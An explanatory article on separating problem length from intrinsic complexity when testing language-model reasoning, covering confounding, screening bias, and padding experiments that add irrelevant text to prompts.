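# Problem length and intrinsic complexity in tests of language-model reasoning

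## What do "length" and "complexity" of a reasoning problem mean?

Researchers test how well large language models reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check. They usually make the problems harder by making them bigger, for example by adding disks to a puzzle, variables to a formula, or people to a riddle about who is lying. A bigger problem takes more words to state, and it often needs a longer answer and harder reasoning. Accuracy usually drops on bigger problems, but the drop looks the same whether the cause is the extra text, the extra steps or the harder reasoning.

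Two invented problems show that a longer problem can be easier than a shorter one. In the addition problem, the solver must add 100 one-digit numbers. This takes 99 additions, but each one is easy and the next step is always obvious. In the subset puzzle, the solver gets the eight numbers 13, 22, 37, 41, 58, 64, 79 and 95 and must pick some that sum to exactly 190. The puzzle fits on one line, but the solver has to search among 256 possible choices for the only one that works. Starting with the largest numbers fails at first, because 95 + 79 leaves 16, 95 + 64 leaves 31, and no smaller numbers in the list add up to either remainder. The answer is 37 + 58 + 95.

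### The quantities that papers call length

Models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both input and output. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of generated logic puzzles, tested models with a limit of 32,000 tokens for input and output together. Much of the output may be a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering. The prompt, trace and answer share the window, so a very long prompt leaves less room for the trace and answer.

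Suppose the problem is "Add 4, 7, 0, 2, 9 and 5. Give the total." and the method is to go from left to right, skipping any zeros. At least five different quantities could be called the length of this problem, and each can change while the other four stay the same.

| Quantity | What it counts | In the tiny problem | A change that moves it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Words or tokens in the problem as given | 11 words | Insert "The numbers come from a blue notebook." |
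| Output length | Tokens that a correct final answer must contain | One number, 27 | Ask for the subtotals instead of the total, so that the answer is 4, 11, 11, 13, 22, 27 |
| Trace length | Tokens the model writes before its final answer | Differs from run to run | The model checks its sum a second time |
| Required steps | Dependent operations that a stated method needs | 4 additions | Replace the 7 and the 9 with zeros, which leaves 2 additions |
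| Size parameter | The setting a designer turns up to make larger instances | 6 numbers | Add a seventh number, 0, and drop the word "the" |

Unlike the other measures, trace length is not fixed by the problem. Two models can solve the same problem with traces of very different lengths, and so can one model on two tries. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the output length that a task implies from the length of a model's actual response. Sorting 80 numbers requires writing out 80 numbers, while finding four numbers with a given sum requires writing only four, however long the search takes.

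The size parameter causes more trouble, because most published graphs put it on the horizontal axis and its meaning changes from puzzle to puzzle. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of reasoning models, used four puzzles with a size parameter N. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of N disks between pegs one disk at a time, the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, where two rows of checkers trade places, it has (N + 1)^2 − 1. At N = 10, the first puzzle takes 1,023 moves and the second takes 120. In the other two puzzles, solution length grows roughly in proportion to N. The prompt for a ten-disk tower can be almost as short as the prompt for a three-disk one.

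As early as 2022, Anil, Wu and colleagues noted in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* that problem length can be defined in many ways. They were studying whether models trained on short problems can solve longer ones. They treated a problem as a starting state transformed by a series of operations, and defined its length as the number of operations. One of their tasks was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The default length is the number of digits, but a 0 doesn't change the parity, so they also built a version in which every string had 30 digits and only the number of 1s varied.

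Anil and colleagues trained LaMDA, a Google model of the time, on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested it on strings with 1 to 30. It was always right within the training range, but on strings with fewer or more ones it did no better on average than guessing. Prompt length cannot explain the failure, because the prompts had not grown. The number of steps alone cannot explain it either, because the model also failed on strings with fewer ones. They concluded that the model had learned to count the ones all at once and match the count to an answer, which does not help with a count it has never met.

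### Why intrinsic complexity has no single definition

Intrinsic complexity is how demanding the reasoning is, regardless of wording or padding. Rewriting the subset puzzle as a long story about a shopper who must spend exactly 190 coins makes the prompt much longer but leaves its intrinsic complexity unchanged. Most researchers would accept this distinction, but they disagree about how to define "demanding" precisely. Their terminology also varies. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) lists task difficulty, problem hardness and complexity among the terms in use, and must first distinguish the difficulty of a class of problems from the difficulty of a single instance.

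The simplest proposal is to count steps. *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) counts the discrete steps in a reasoning trace, and calls the correspondence between depth of reasoning and difficulty "the core definition of cognitive complexity". This may work well enough within one family of similar problems, but the two problems above show why it is harder to apply across families. The addition problem takes 99 steps, while the solution to the subset puzzle, once found, takes only two additions. Ranking the puzzle as harder requires counting the failed attempts too, and their number depends on how the solver searches.

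One solver might list all 256 selections. Another might start from the largest number and backtrack at each dead end. A third might notice that 190 is twice 95, take the 95, and look for other numbers that add up to 95. If the target changes from 190 to 238, the prompt stays the same length and there is again an answer with three numbers. The solver who starts from the largest number succeeds immediately, with 95 + 79 + 64. The solver who lists every selection before checking any of them does the same work as before. Whether the new puzzle is easier therefore depends on the method.

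Adding 100 numbers takes 99 additions, but how many must be done in sequence depends on the method. If the numbers are added one after another, all 99 additions form a single chain, each depending on the one before. If they are added in pairs, and the sums are then added in pairs, the longest chain has only 7 additions. Anil and colleagues found that the length of this longest chain, which they call computational graph depth, tracked the difficulty of short computer programs for their models better than the number of operations did. Papers on the same task can also count steps differently. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, describe reasoning tasks as simple machines that move from state to state, and count five steps for the parity of 00110, one per digit. Anil and colleagues counted only the ones, which gives two for the same string.

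Besides length, Lee and colleagues measure the number of states the machine needs. Computing parity takes two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A machine that finds the remainder when the number of ones is divided by three needs three states, but it still takes five steps on a string of five digits. So a task can become more intricate without requiring more steps.

Computer science has a standard way to avoid the dependence on method, which is to judge a problem by the most efficient method there is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, theorists take each input size n, find the slowest case of that size, and define the worst-case time as

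t(n) = max { time(x) : |x| = n }

where time(x) is the number of basic steps the method takes on input x. They then ask how fast t(n) grows with n. For sorting, it grows only a little faster than the list itself. Choosing numbers that sum to a target, the general form of the subset puzzle, is NP-hard: it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and the time that all known methods take on the worst cases grows exponentially as the list and the numbers in it get longer.

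This notion of intrinsic difficulty is rigorous, but it applies to infinite families of problems, not to single ones. For the single puzzle with target 190, the fastest program just prints "37, 58, 95". The slowest case of a given size may also be far from typical. According to the encyclopedia, some NP-hard problems are quick to solve on average, or on large classes of the instances that people care about.

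Wu and colleagues found that the classical ranking predicts little for language models. They gave twelve algorithmic tasks to five open-weight reasoning models from the Nemotron, gpt-oss and Qwen3 families, and compared each task's worst-case time with the number of tokens the models used. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.01 to 0.21. With lists of 80 numbers, the largest Nemotron model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset sum, which is NP-hard. Wu and colleagues suggest that output length is the likely reason, since a model can make a mistake at many points in a long sorted list. These results do not contradict complexity theory, because generated lists of 80 numbers need not be worst cases, but they do mean that a label such as "NP-hard" cannot be used as a measure of how difficult a particular test question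 is.

Theorists have also tried to measure the complexity of single instances. *Certificate-Sensitive Subset Sum* (Salas, 2025) counts how many different sums a list of numbers can produce. Eight copies of the number 1 give only nine sums, from 0 to 8, while 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 give 256. The doubling list is the worst possible for an algorithm that lists every sum. But repeatedly taking the largest number that still fits reaches any target with that list in at most eight steps, so this measure of difficulty still depends on the solving method.

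A more general measure is instance complexity, which Ko, Orponen, Schöning and Watanabe introduced in 1986. Kummer's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* describes the instance complexity of a yes-or-no question as the length of the shortest program that answers it correctly and never gives a wrong answer to any other question of the same kind, though it may reply "don't know". This rules out a program that says yes to everything, but allows one that stores this one question with its answer and replies "don't know" to the rest. Instance complexity therefore can't exceed the length of the question by more than a constant, which seriously limits its use for separating complexity from prompt length.

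The difficulty of a problem may always depend on who is solving it. Hernández-Orallo (2015) argues for this in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* using division. The problem 1252/626 looks harder than 6/3, but both answers are 2, and a solver that only ever faced these two problems could memorize that answer. The first is harder only when the task is division in general. Even then, 13528/13528 looks easy only to a solver with a shortcut for equal numbers, and it may take more work than 1252/626 by ordinary long division. The same applies to judging which of two panels has fewer dots. All panels are about equally easy for a solver that counts the dots, but one that samples random points of the picture has trouble when the numbers of dots are close.

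*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines the difficulty of a problem as the smallest part of a model's own reasoning trace after which that model can give the right answer, and states that the result depends on the model. Difficulty for models also seems to differ from difficulty for people. Wu and colleagues ranked 200 mathematics problems by how accuracy rose with the tokens allowed. The rankings for the five models agreed moderately well with one another, but hardly at all with labels meant to approximate difficulty for people (correlations between −0.11 and 0.00). Those labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses human difficulty data and finds a similar gap in how models judge difficulty, rather than in their success at solving problems. GPT-5's rankings correlated with the human ones at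 only 0.34, and the models agreed more with each other than with the human data.

A claim that one problem is more complex than another is therefore incomplete without a measure, and often without a method or solver as well. "Intrinsic complexity" is still a useful name for what the various measures are meant to capture, including those based on a problem's logical structure.

### How size drives length and complexity together

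These distinctions matter for interpreting test results because a problem's size parameter can affect accuracy through prompt length, output length and intrinsic complexity. When a designer increases the size, all three can affect accuracy at the same time, and a graph of accuracy against size shows only the combined result.

A drop in accuracy as prompts get longer doesn't show that long prompts make models fail, because the size parameter is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so distorts the apparent link between them. It lengthens the prompts, and it also lowers accuracy through output length and complexity. The claim that complexity makes models fail has the same problem, since the size parameter also affects accuracy through prompt length and output length. Experiments can address both problems by changing one of these three quantities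 while holding the other two fixed. For example, they can pad a puzzle with irrelevant sentences, or change the target from 238 to 190 and leave the rest of the prompt alone.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a check of this kind, for training instead of testing. It measured how many training steps a model needed to reach a target accuracy on logic problems of various depths. Problems made only of if-then rules, at depth 96, had prompts of about 3,000 tokens and took 80 steps. Problems that also used quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"), at depth 8, had prompts of 744 tokens and took 98 steps. The problems with shorter prompts took more steps, so prompt length cannot explain why they were slower to learn.

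In the diagram, trace length comes after prompt length and complexity and before accuracy, because a model produces its trace in response to the problem. Comparing only problems with equally long traces would therefore hide part of the effect of prompt length and complexity on accuracy. Required steps are harder to place. Some researchers treat them as a kind of length and others as a measure of complexity. The addition problem has 99 steps, all of them easy, which shows why both choices are reasonable. But researchers who report that they held complexity fixed should also say whether they fixed the number of steps.

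## Why do longer problems usually turn out to be harder?

Longer problems are usually harder because the people and programs that write them rarely add words without adding something to work out. In generated puzzles, increasing the size parameter often makes the text longer and the solution harder to work out. People writing problems need more sentences to describe a more complicated situation.

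### Where the correlation comes from

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 15 puzzle types in English and Korean, includes a common puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. The benchmark makes this puzzle harder by raising the number of variables from 9 to 14 and the number of conditions from 36–54 to 115–170. Each new condition lengthens the prompt, and the solver must reconcile it with all the others. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly ties its puzzles' difficulty levels to grid size and the density of clues.

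This correlation results from a design choice, though. Choi and colleagues defined difficulty by measured accuracy, adjusting each generator until Gemini 3 Flash solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. An obvious measure of size grew from easy to hard in only 8 of the 15 puzzle types. In five others it stayed fixed or changed irregularly. Hard Sudokus, for example, have the same 9 × 9 grid as easy ones but start with 33 filled cells instead of 41.

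The remaining two types got harder even though one measure of length shrank. In the English cipher puzzle, the hard version shortened the hidden message from 20–24 characters to 6–10 but added a second layer of encryption, and accuracy fell by 52 percentage points. In a puzzle about Korean family terms, the hard version shortened the chain of relations from 4–5 links to 2–3 but increased the irrelevant lines of dialogue from 15 to 112, and accuracy fell from 77% to 31%. The extra dialogue may not be the only cause, because the hard version also had more close relatives whose Korean terms are easy to confuse.

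Each extra fact in a word problem usually adds words to the question and a step to the solution. In *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?*, Srivatsa and Kochmar (2024) tested four open models, the largest being Llama2-70B, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The models did worse on longer questions with many noun phrases, and on questions whose solutions needed more operations and more kinds of operations.

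Longer answers contribute to the correlation between problem length and difficulty. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), success at one proof-writing task fell rapidly as the problems grew and correlated strongly with proof length. A long proof has more places for a mistake, but a theorem that needs a long proof may also be harder to prove. Length alone did not make a proof fail, since for some strong models, including GPT-5.2, the correct proofs were longer on average than the models' proofs overall.

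Difficulty labels give a rough idea of how much of the pattern is due to length. *CogMath* (2025) compared the five difficulty levels of MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, with five equal-sized groups sorted by length. Models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2.5 did worse as difficulty or length increased, but their performance fell less with length than with difficulty.

### A test on 607 new mathematics problems

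*Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) is the most direct study of this correlation. Experts, including International Mathematical Olympiad medalists, wrote 607 original problems between November 2025 and January 2026. Each problem has a single whole-number answer, needs at least three reasoning steps and comes with a full solution by its author. None was available online, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

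Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three OpenAI models (GPT 5, GPT 4.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B) each tried every problem five times. GPT 5 failed on 42% of its attempts, GPT 4.1 on 86%, and the other three on about 70%. Cabrera and colleagues then averaged each problem's failure rate across the models and compared it with the number of words in the prompt and in the author's solution. The rank correlation with failure was 0.28 for prompt length and 0.32 for solution length. Both correlations are very unlikely to be chance, but they are modest. Prompt length accounts for about 8% of the variation in how the problems rank by failure (0.28 squared).

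To estimate how fast failure rises with length, they fitted a mixed-effects regression, which allows each model its own baseline and its own sensitivity to length:

failure rate = β₀ + β₁L + uₘ + vₘL + ε, where L = ln(1 + number of words)

Here β₀ and β₁ are the average baseline and slope, uₘ and vₘ are model m's departures from them, and ε is the variation left over. For prompt length, β₁ was 0.118. Doubling the word count adds about ln 2, or 0.693, to L, so the predicted failure rate rises by 0.118 × 0.693 ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A model that fails on 60% of 50-word problems would be expected to fail on about 68% of 100-word problems. With a standard error of 0.037, the plausible range for the rise is roughly 3 to 13 points. For solution length, the slope was 0.137, and the predicted rise is 9 or 10 points per doubling.

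Cabrera and colleagues call the variation in slope between models minimal, which seems too strong. The estimated variance of 0.006 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08, which is two-thirds of the average slope. Some models could therefore be several times as sensitive to length as others, but five models are too few to tell. The regression also has no term for the individual problem, although if one model fails a problem, the others are likely to fail it too. Cabrera and colleagues propose adding such a term, among other improvements.

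The researchers call their results "descriptive rather than causal", mainly because nobody assigned the lengths. Each problem's writer used as many words as it seemed to need, so the longer problems may also contain harder mathematics. All the prompts fit easily within the models' context windows, which rules out one simple way that length could hurt performance, but complexity could still account for the whole effect.

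Solution length may be a better measure of complexity than problem length, since the models never see the solution and its words can't distract them. But it also depends on the author. The paper's sample problem is to find the whole numbers m from 1 to 30 for which no rectangle has whole-number sides u and v such that uv = m¹⁹ and v − 3u is a multiple of 14. The printed solution takes five steps and several hundred words to work through the cases. A terser author could present the same mathematics in a fraction of the words by saying that 3m must leave the same remainder as a square when divided by 7, which rules out 14 values, and that of the others only 13 fails.

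### How a missing variable changes the slope

Statisticians call the error that comes from leaving complexity out of such a regression omitted-variable bias. Suppose that the true relationship is

failure = a + b × length + c × complexity

and that, across the problems in the test, complexity rises by f for each unit of length. Random variation is left out here for simplicity. Putting the second relationship into the first shows that a regression on length alone estimates

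apparent length slope = b + c × f

The bias is c × f, so it is zero only if complexity has no effect on failure or has no linear relationship with length in the test set. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) extends this formula to several variables.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling a problem's word count by itself raises the failure rate by 2 percentage points, and that each additional point on a complexity score raises it by 10. If problems with twice as many words are also half a point more complex on average, the apparent effect of a doubling is 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7 percentage points, although length causes only 2 of them.

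The apparent slope alone doesn't determine this split. A true length slope of 0.07 with no bias would give the same graph, and so would a true slope of −0.01 with a bias of 0.08, which would mean that longer wording helps. Cabrera and colleagues found 8 points per doubling, which is compatible with all three kinds of explanation.

The bias can also differ between test sets for the same model, because f is a property of the problems, not the model. If a designer makes hard puzzles shorter, as in the English cipher, f is negative. With f = −0.5, the apparent slope would be 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, and longer problems would look easier even though length still does a little harm. Padding the same problem with irrelevant text makes f zero, because the complexity stays the same. Benchmarks such as *CogniLoad* can also make f zero by varying length and difficulty independently.

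### What screening does to a problem set

Cabrera and colleagues first tested the experts' problems on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking, and rejected or revised any that did not make the models fail. Such screening can change the relationship between length and complexity.

*Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes a university that admits students for academic ability, sporting ability or both. Even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants, they become negatively correlated among admitted students, because those who are weak at sport must have got in for academic ability. Statisticians call this collider bias. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) point out in *Collider scope* that researchers often assume selection distorts averages but leaves associations mostly intact, but this can be wrong.

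The same can happen to mathematics problems. In the invented example below, authors write 400 problems whose length and complexity are unrelated. Greater length and greater complexity each raise the failure rate by 40 percentage points. The screen keeps only the problems that the screening model fails.

| Type of problem | Written | Failure rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | 100 | 10% | 10 |
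| Short and complex | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Long and simple | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Long and complex | 100 | 90% | 90 |

Half of the short problems were complex before the screening. Afterward, 50 of the 60 remaining short problems are complex, compared with 90 of the 140 remaining long problems. Suppose a second model has the same failure rate as the first on each type of problem, and its mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the first model's. It would fail on 43.3% of the remaining short problems and 75.7% of the remaining long ones. The screening therefore reduces the apparent effect of length from its true 40 points to about 32.

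In the real problem set, this effect would work against omitted-variable bias. But the authors could also revise a problem that the screening models had solved, and adding another condition is an obvious way to do so. This would make the problem both longer and more complex, which would strengthen the correlation. Which effect was larger is unknown, so the slope of 0.118 could overestimate or underestimate the effect of length.

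Screening also depends on which model does it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that sets built to defeat one model were harder for all models, but disproportionately hard for that one. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took a Ukrainian judges' exam and removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the four options alone. On the remaining questions, with only the options shown, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 52%.

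Cabrera and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem because neither of their screening models was among the five they tested. But their results still describe an unusual set of problems. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that keeping only the questions a model fails can remove whole skills from a test if the model has mastered them. The relationship between length and failure may be quite different on ordinary problems, most of which a strong model solves.

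### Adjusting for a poor measure of complexity

The obvious remedy for omitted-variable bias is to put complexity into the regression. This works only as well as the measure of complexity does.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Solve longer Math Word Problems Better?*, found that the GSM8K problems that GPT-3.5-turbo got wrong were significantly longer than those it got right. To check whether the longer problems were simply harder, they counted the steps in GPT-3.5-turbo's own solutions and tested whether problems with more steps had longer prompts. They found no significant relationship (P = 0.15) and concluded that they had ruled out difficulty as a confounder.

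This conclusion doesn't follow, because failing to find a significant relationship doesn't show that there is none. The step count is also a weak measure of difficulty, because a model that goes wrong can take many steps on an easy problem and skip steps on a hard one. Xu and colleagues have better evidence elsewhere in the paper, where they lengthen the story around a problem without changing its conditions.

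Adjusting for a noisy complexity score removes only part of the bias. Suppose, in the earlier invented example, that among problems of equal length 60% of the variation in the score reflects real complexity and 40% is random error. The adjustment then removes 60% of the bias, and the length slope falls from 0.07 to 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is still twice the true value of 0.02.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it to 0.33, still highly significant, while adjusting for the actual temperature reduced it to −0.02. A larger sample makes a false finding more likely to pass a significance test, because the random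 error shrinks but the leftover bias remains.

Sorting problems into similar groups has the same weakness. Srivatsa and Kochmar divided the GSM8K training questions into 100 clusters by mathematical features, such as the number and kinds of operations. In one cluster of 62 questions, longer questions had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.42. This suggests that length matters even when the mathematics is similar. However, they reported only a few notable clusters, and with 100 clusters, some strong correlations will occur by chance. Questions with the same operations can also differ in how hard it is to see which operation comes next.

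Asking a language model to rate difficulty is an easy alternative, but its ratings can depend on length. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a model's difficulty labels for data science course questions rose with the length of the questions and answer options, and were largely a proxy for text length. Adjusting for such labels would remove much of the effect of length itself and could leave most of the complexity uncontrolled.

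### Adjusting for something that length causes

A researcher can also adjust for too much, for example by holding trace length fixed even though it depends partly on prompt length. Suppose that doubling the prompt raises the failure rate by 6 percentage points, 4 of them because the model writes a longer trace and makes an error in it. Comparing only attempts with equally long traces would show an effect of 2 points.

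Adjusting for trace length can also make the estimate too high. Suppose that the longer prompt directly lowers accuracy by 6 points but also leads the model to work more carefully, which raises accuracy by 4. The true total harm is 2 points, and adjusting for trace length would raise the estimate to 6. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows the same error in a simulation of education and breast cancer. More education raised the risk by 2 percentage points overall. It also reduced smoking, which lowered the risk, so adjusting for smoking removed this protective effect and raised the estimate to 13 points.

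Whether to adjust for trace length therefore depends on the question. Someone choosing between a short and a long version of a prompt needs the total effect of prompt length, and should leave trace length out of the regression. A researcher who wants to know whether long prompts also lower accuracy in ways that don't involve trace length has a reason to include it, but must also account for anything else that affects both trace length and accuracy. Complexity is the most obvious such factor, so this analysis also needs a good measure of complexity.

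## Does a longer prompt lower accuracy when the problem stays the same?

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt lowers accuracy for many models even when the problem stays the same. The size of the drop depends on the model, the added text, the problem's position in the prompt and the problem's difficulty. Researchers measure the drop with padding experiments, which compare a model's accuracy on the same problems with and without distractors (text that isn't needed for the answer). Each problem keeps its answer and solution, so intrinsic complexity cannot explain a difference between the two scores.

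Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, ran an early experiment of this kind with true-or-false questions that each required two facts. For example, a model had to decide whether Samantha is younger than Julian, given that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. As padding lengthened the prompts to 3,000 tokens, the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing gets about half of these questions right, so the models lost more than half of their margin over chance. Accuracy also fell when the padding only repeated the relevant passages, so irrelevant content was not the only cause.

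### Finding the evidence and using it

A model may fail on a padded problem because it can't find the relevant facts among the filler, or because it finds them but fails to use them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put each problem's evidence first, then the filler, then the question. One task gave the values of 50 variables, and the model had to add three of them. The other problems came from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

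In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy on them fell from 63% to 39%. On the variable sums, its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, and exact recitation fell from 100% to 83%. Failed recitations would explain only 17 of the 85 points lost, even if every one led to a wrong answer.

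A model that can recite the evidence may still overlook some of it while solving the problem. Du and colleagues therefore also tried fillers that distract less. They replaced the essays with whitespace, first between the evidence and the question and then before both. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not draw on it at all, which left only a gap between the positions of the evidence and the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

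| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace before both | Masked filler between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96–97% | 85 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | 12 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |

Essays lowered accuracy on the variable sums far more than whitespace did, so distraction clearly matters there. But masked filler, which can't distract the model or hide the evidence, still lowered accuracy about as much as whitespace or more. That loss must come from the distance between the evidence and the question. Llama also lost accuracy when the whitespace came first and the question directly followed the evidence, so distance isn't the only cause either.

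Du and colleagues summarize the accuracy losses as 13.9% to 85%. These are percentage points, and the full results include smaller losses, such as Llama's 12 points on GSM8K. The phrase "perfect retrieval" in the title is also a little too strong. For Mistral-7B, the other small open model they tested, the share of MMLU problems recited exactly fell by 29 points at 30,000 tokens, close to the model's limit of 32,000.

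Larger models did better. With whitespace as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every variable sum right at every length. GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens, while Gemini gained 6. The Claude results are hard to use because the paper prints identical figures for the variable sums and HumanEval, and calls the model both Claude 3.7 and Claude 3.5. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on these three models, so some of their losses could be due to the models failing to find the evidence.

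Mistral-7B solved only 35.5% of the GSM8K problems when the prompt also contained 26,250 tokens of essays. Its accuracy rose to 66.7% when it first recited the evidence and then solved the problem in a new prompt without the essays. This supports the main conclusion, because the model could find the information in the long prompt but used it much better in a short one.

### Why reasoning models write less

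Reasoning models could in principle avoid this problem by restating the relevant facts in their traces. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five of them on two difficult benchmarks: IMOAnswerBench, which has 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems with short answers, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Each problem came after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled "old data" so that the models could easily see that the plays were irrelevant.

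| Model | IMOAnswerBench accuracy (%) | Trace tokens | GPQA-Diamond accuracy (%) | Trace tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 | 85.1 → 82.1 | 12,364 → 6,939 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 | 84.1 → 82.6 | 3,638 → 2,047 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 | 78.3 → 57.6 | 10,762 → 3,711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 | 89.6 → 89.6 | 12,927 → 10,922 |
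| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 | 81.6 → 78.0 | 11,121 → 7,619 |

With the plays added, every model wrote shorter traces on both benchmarks, and accuracy fell in every case except Gemini on GPQA-Diamond. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance. Gemini's 2.5-point drop on IMOAnswerBench, for example, amounts to ten problems. The plays did not reduce the space for reasoning, since each model could use up to 80,000 tokens for its trace with or without them.

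Rodionov and colleagues report their largest reduction, 74%, in a different condition, where the model had already solved an unrelated problem in the same conversation. Gemini's traces on GPQA-Diamond shrank from 12,927 tokens to 3,334, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. Much of the original trace was apparently unnecessary for those questions.

The models mostly shortened the checking they do after reaching an answer. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner with the irrelevant text, but the part of the trace after that answer shrank by 36%. This could have been a side effect of differences earlier in the trace. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt, keeping the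 rest of the trace identical.

Qwen3-32B ended its trace within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000 tokens. The model also wrote "wait", which often introduces a second check, about half as often. So the prompt itself made the model stop sooner. The effect varies by model. When Gemma 4 31B continued traces it had first written with the plays in the prompt, it ended 16% of them whether or not the plays were still there. Replacing the plays with an earlier exchange about another problem raised this to 33%.

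### Do shorter traces cause the loss?

The extra text might lower accuracy by shortening the traces, or it might shorten the traces and lower accuracy separately. Rodionov and colleagues ran two experiments that help distinguish these explanations. In the first, they took traces written with the plays in the prompt, removed the plays, added an instruction to check everything again, and let the model continue. Gemma's accuracy on IMOAnswerBench rose from 67.0% to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it scored on the original problems. Qwen3.5-27B rose only from 67.8% to 69.3%, well short of its original 74.5%. Missing checks may therefore explain most of Gemma's loss, but they explain much less of Qwen's. When the plays stayed in the prompt, the same instruction helped both models less.

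In the second experiment, they trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, on examples that contained irrelevant text. After this training, 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened its traces on MATH-500 by only 2%, compared with 29% before it. Accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before.

How much of the harm an adjustment for trace length would hide therefore seems to differ from model to model.

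### The loss depends on difficulty

Irrelevant text lowers accuracy more on some problems than on others. Rodionov and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b on each of 30 problems from IMOAnswerBench, 50 times with the plays and 50 times without. They sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard by the model's accuracy without the plays. Both models lost accuracy mainly on the medium and hard problems. Thirty problems are too few to establish exactly how the loss grows with difficulty, but the pattern makes it harder to correct a benchmark for prompt length.

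Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has these accuracies:

| | Short prompt | Long prompt | Loss from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Hard problem | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

If a model's accuracy falls from 95% on short, easy problems to 60% on long, hard ones, a benchmark that makes problems longer and harder at the same time can't show how much of the 35-point drop is due to length. A researcher who pads the easy problems finds that length lowers accuracy by 1 point, and attributes the other 34 to difficulty. Another who pads the hard problems finds that length lowers accuracy by 10 points, and attributes 25 to difficulty. Both measurements are correct, but the estimates differ by 9 points because that part of the drop occurs only when a problem is both long and hard.

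Statisticians call this an interaction, and they represent it by adding a product to the regression:

failure = a + b × length + c × complexity + d × length × complexity

The effect of length is now b + d × complexity, so it varies with complexity unless d is zero. In the example, with length and complexity each set to 0 or 1, a is 5 points, b is 1, c is 25 and d is 9. Estimating d requires easy and hard problems at both lengths. Researchers often choose easy problems because models solve them reliably, but padding only those problems gives an estimate of b and not of d.

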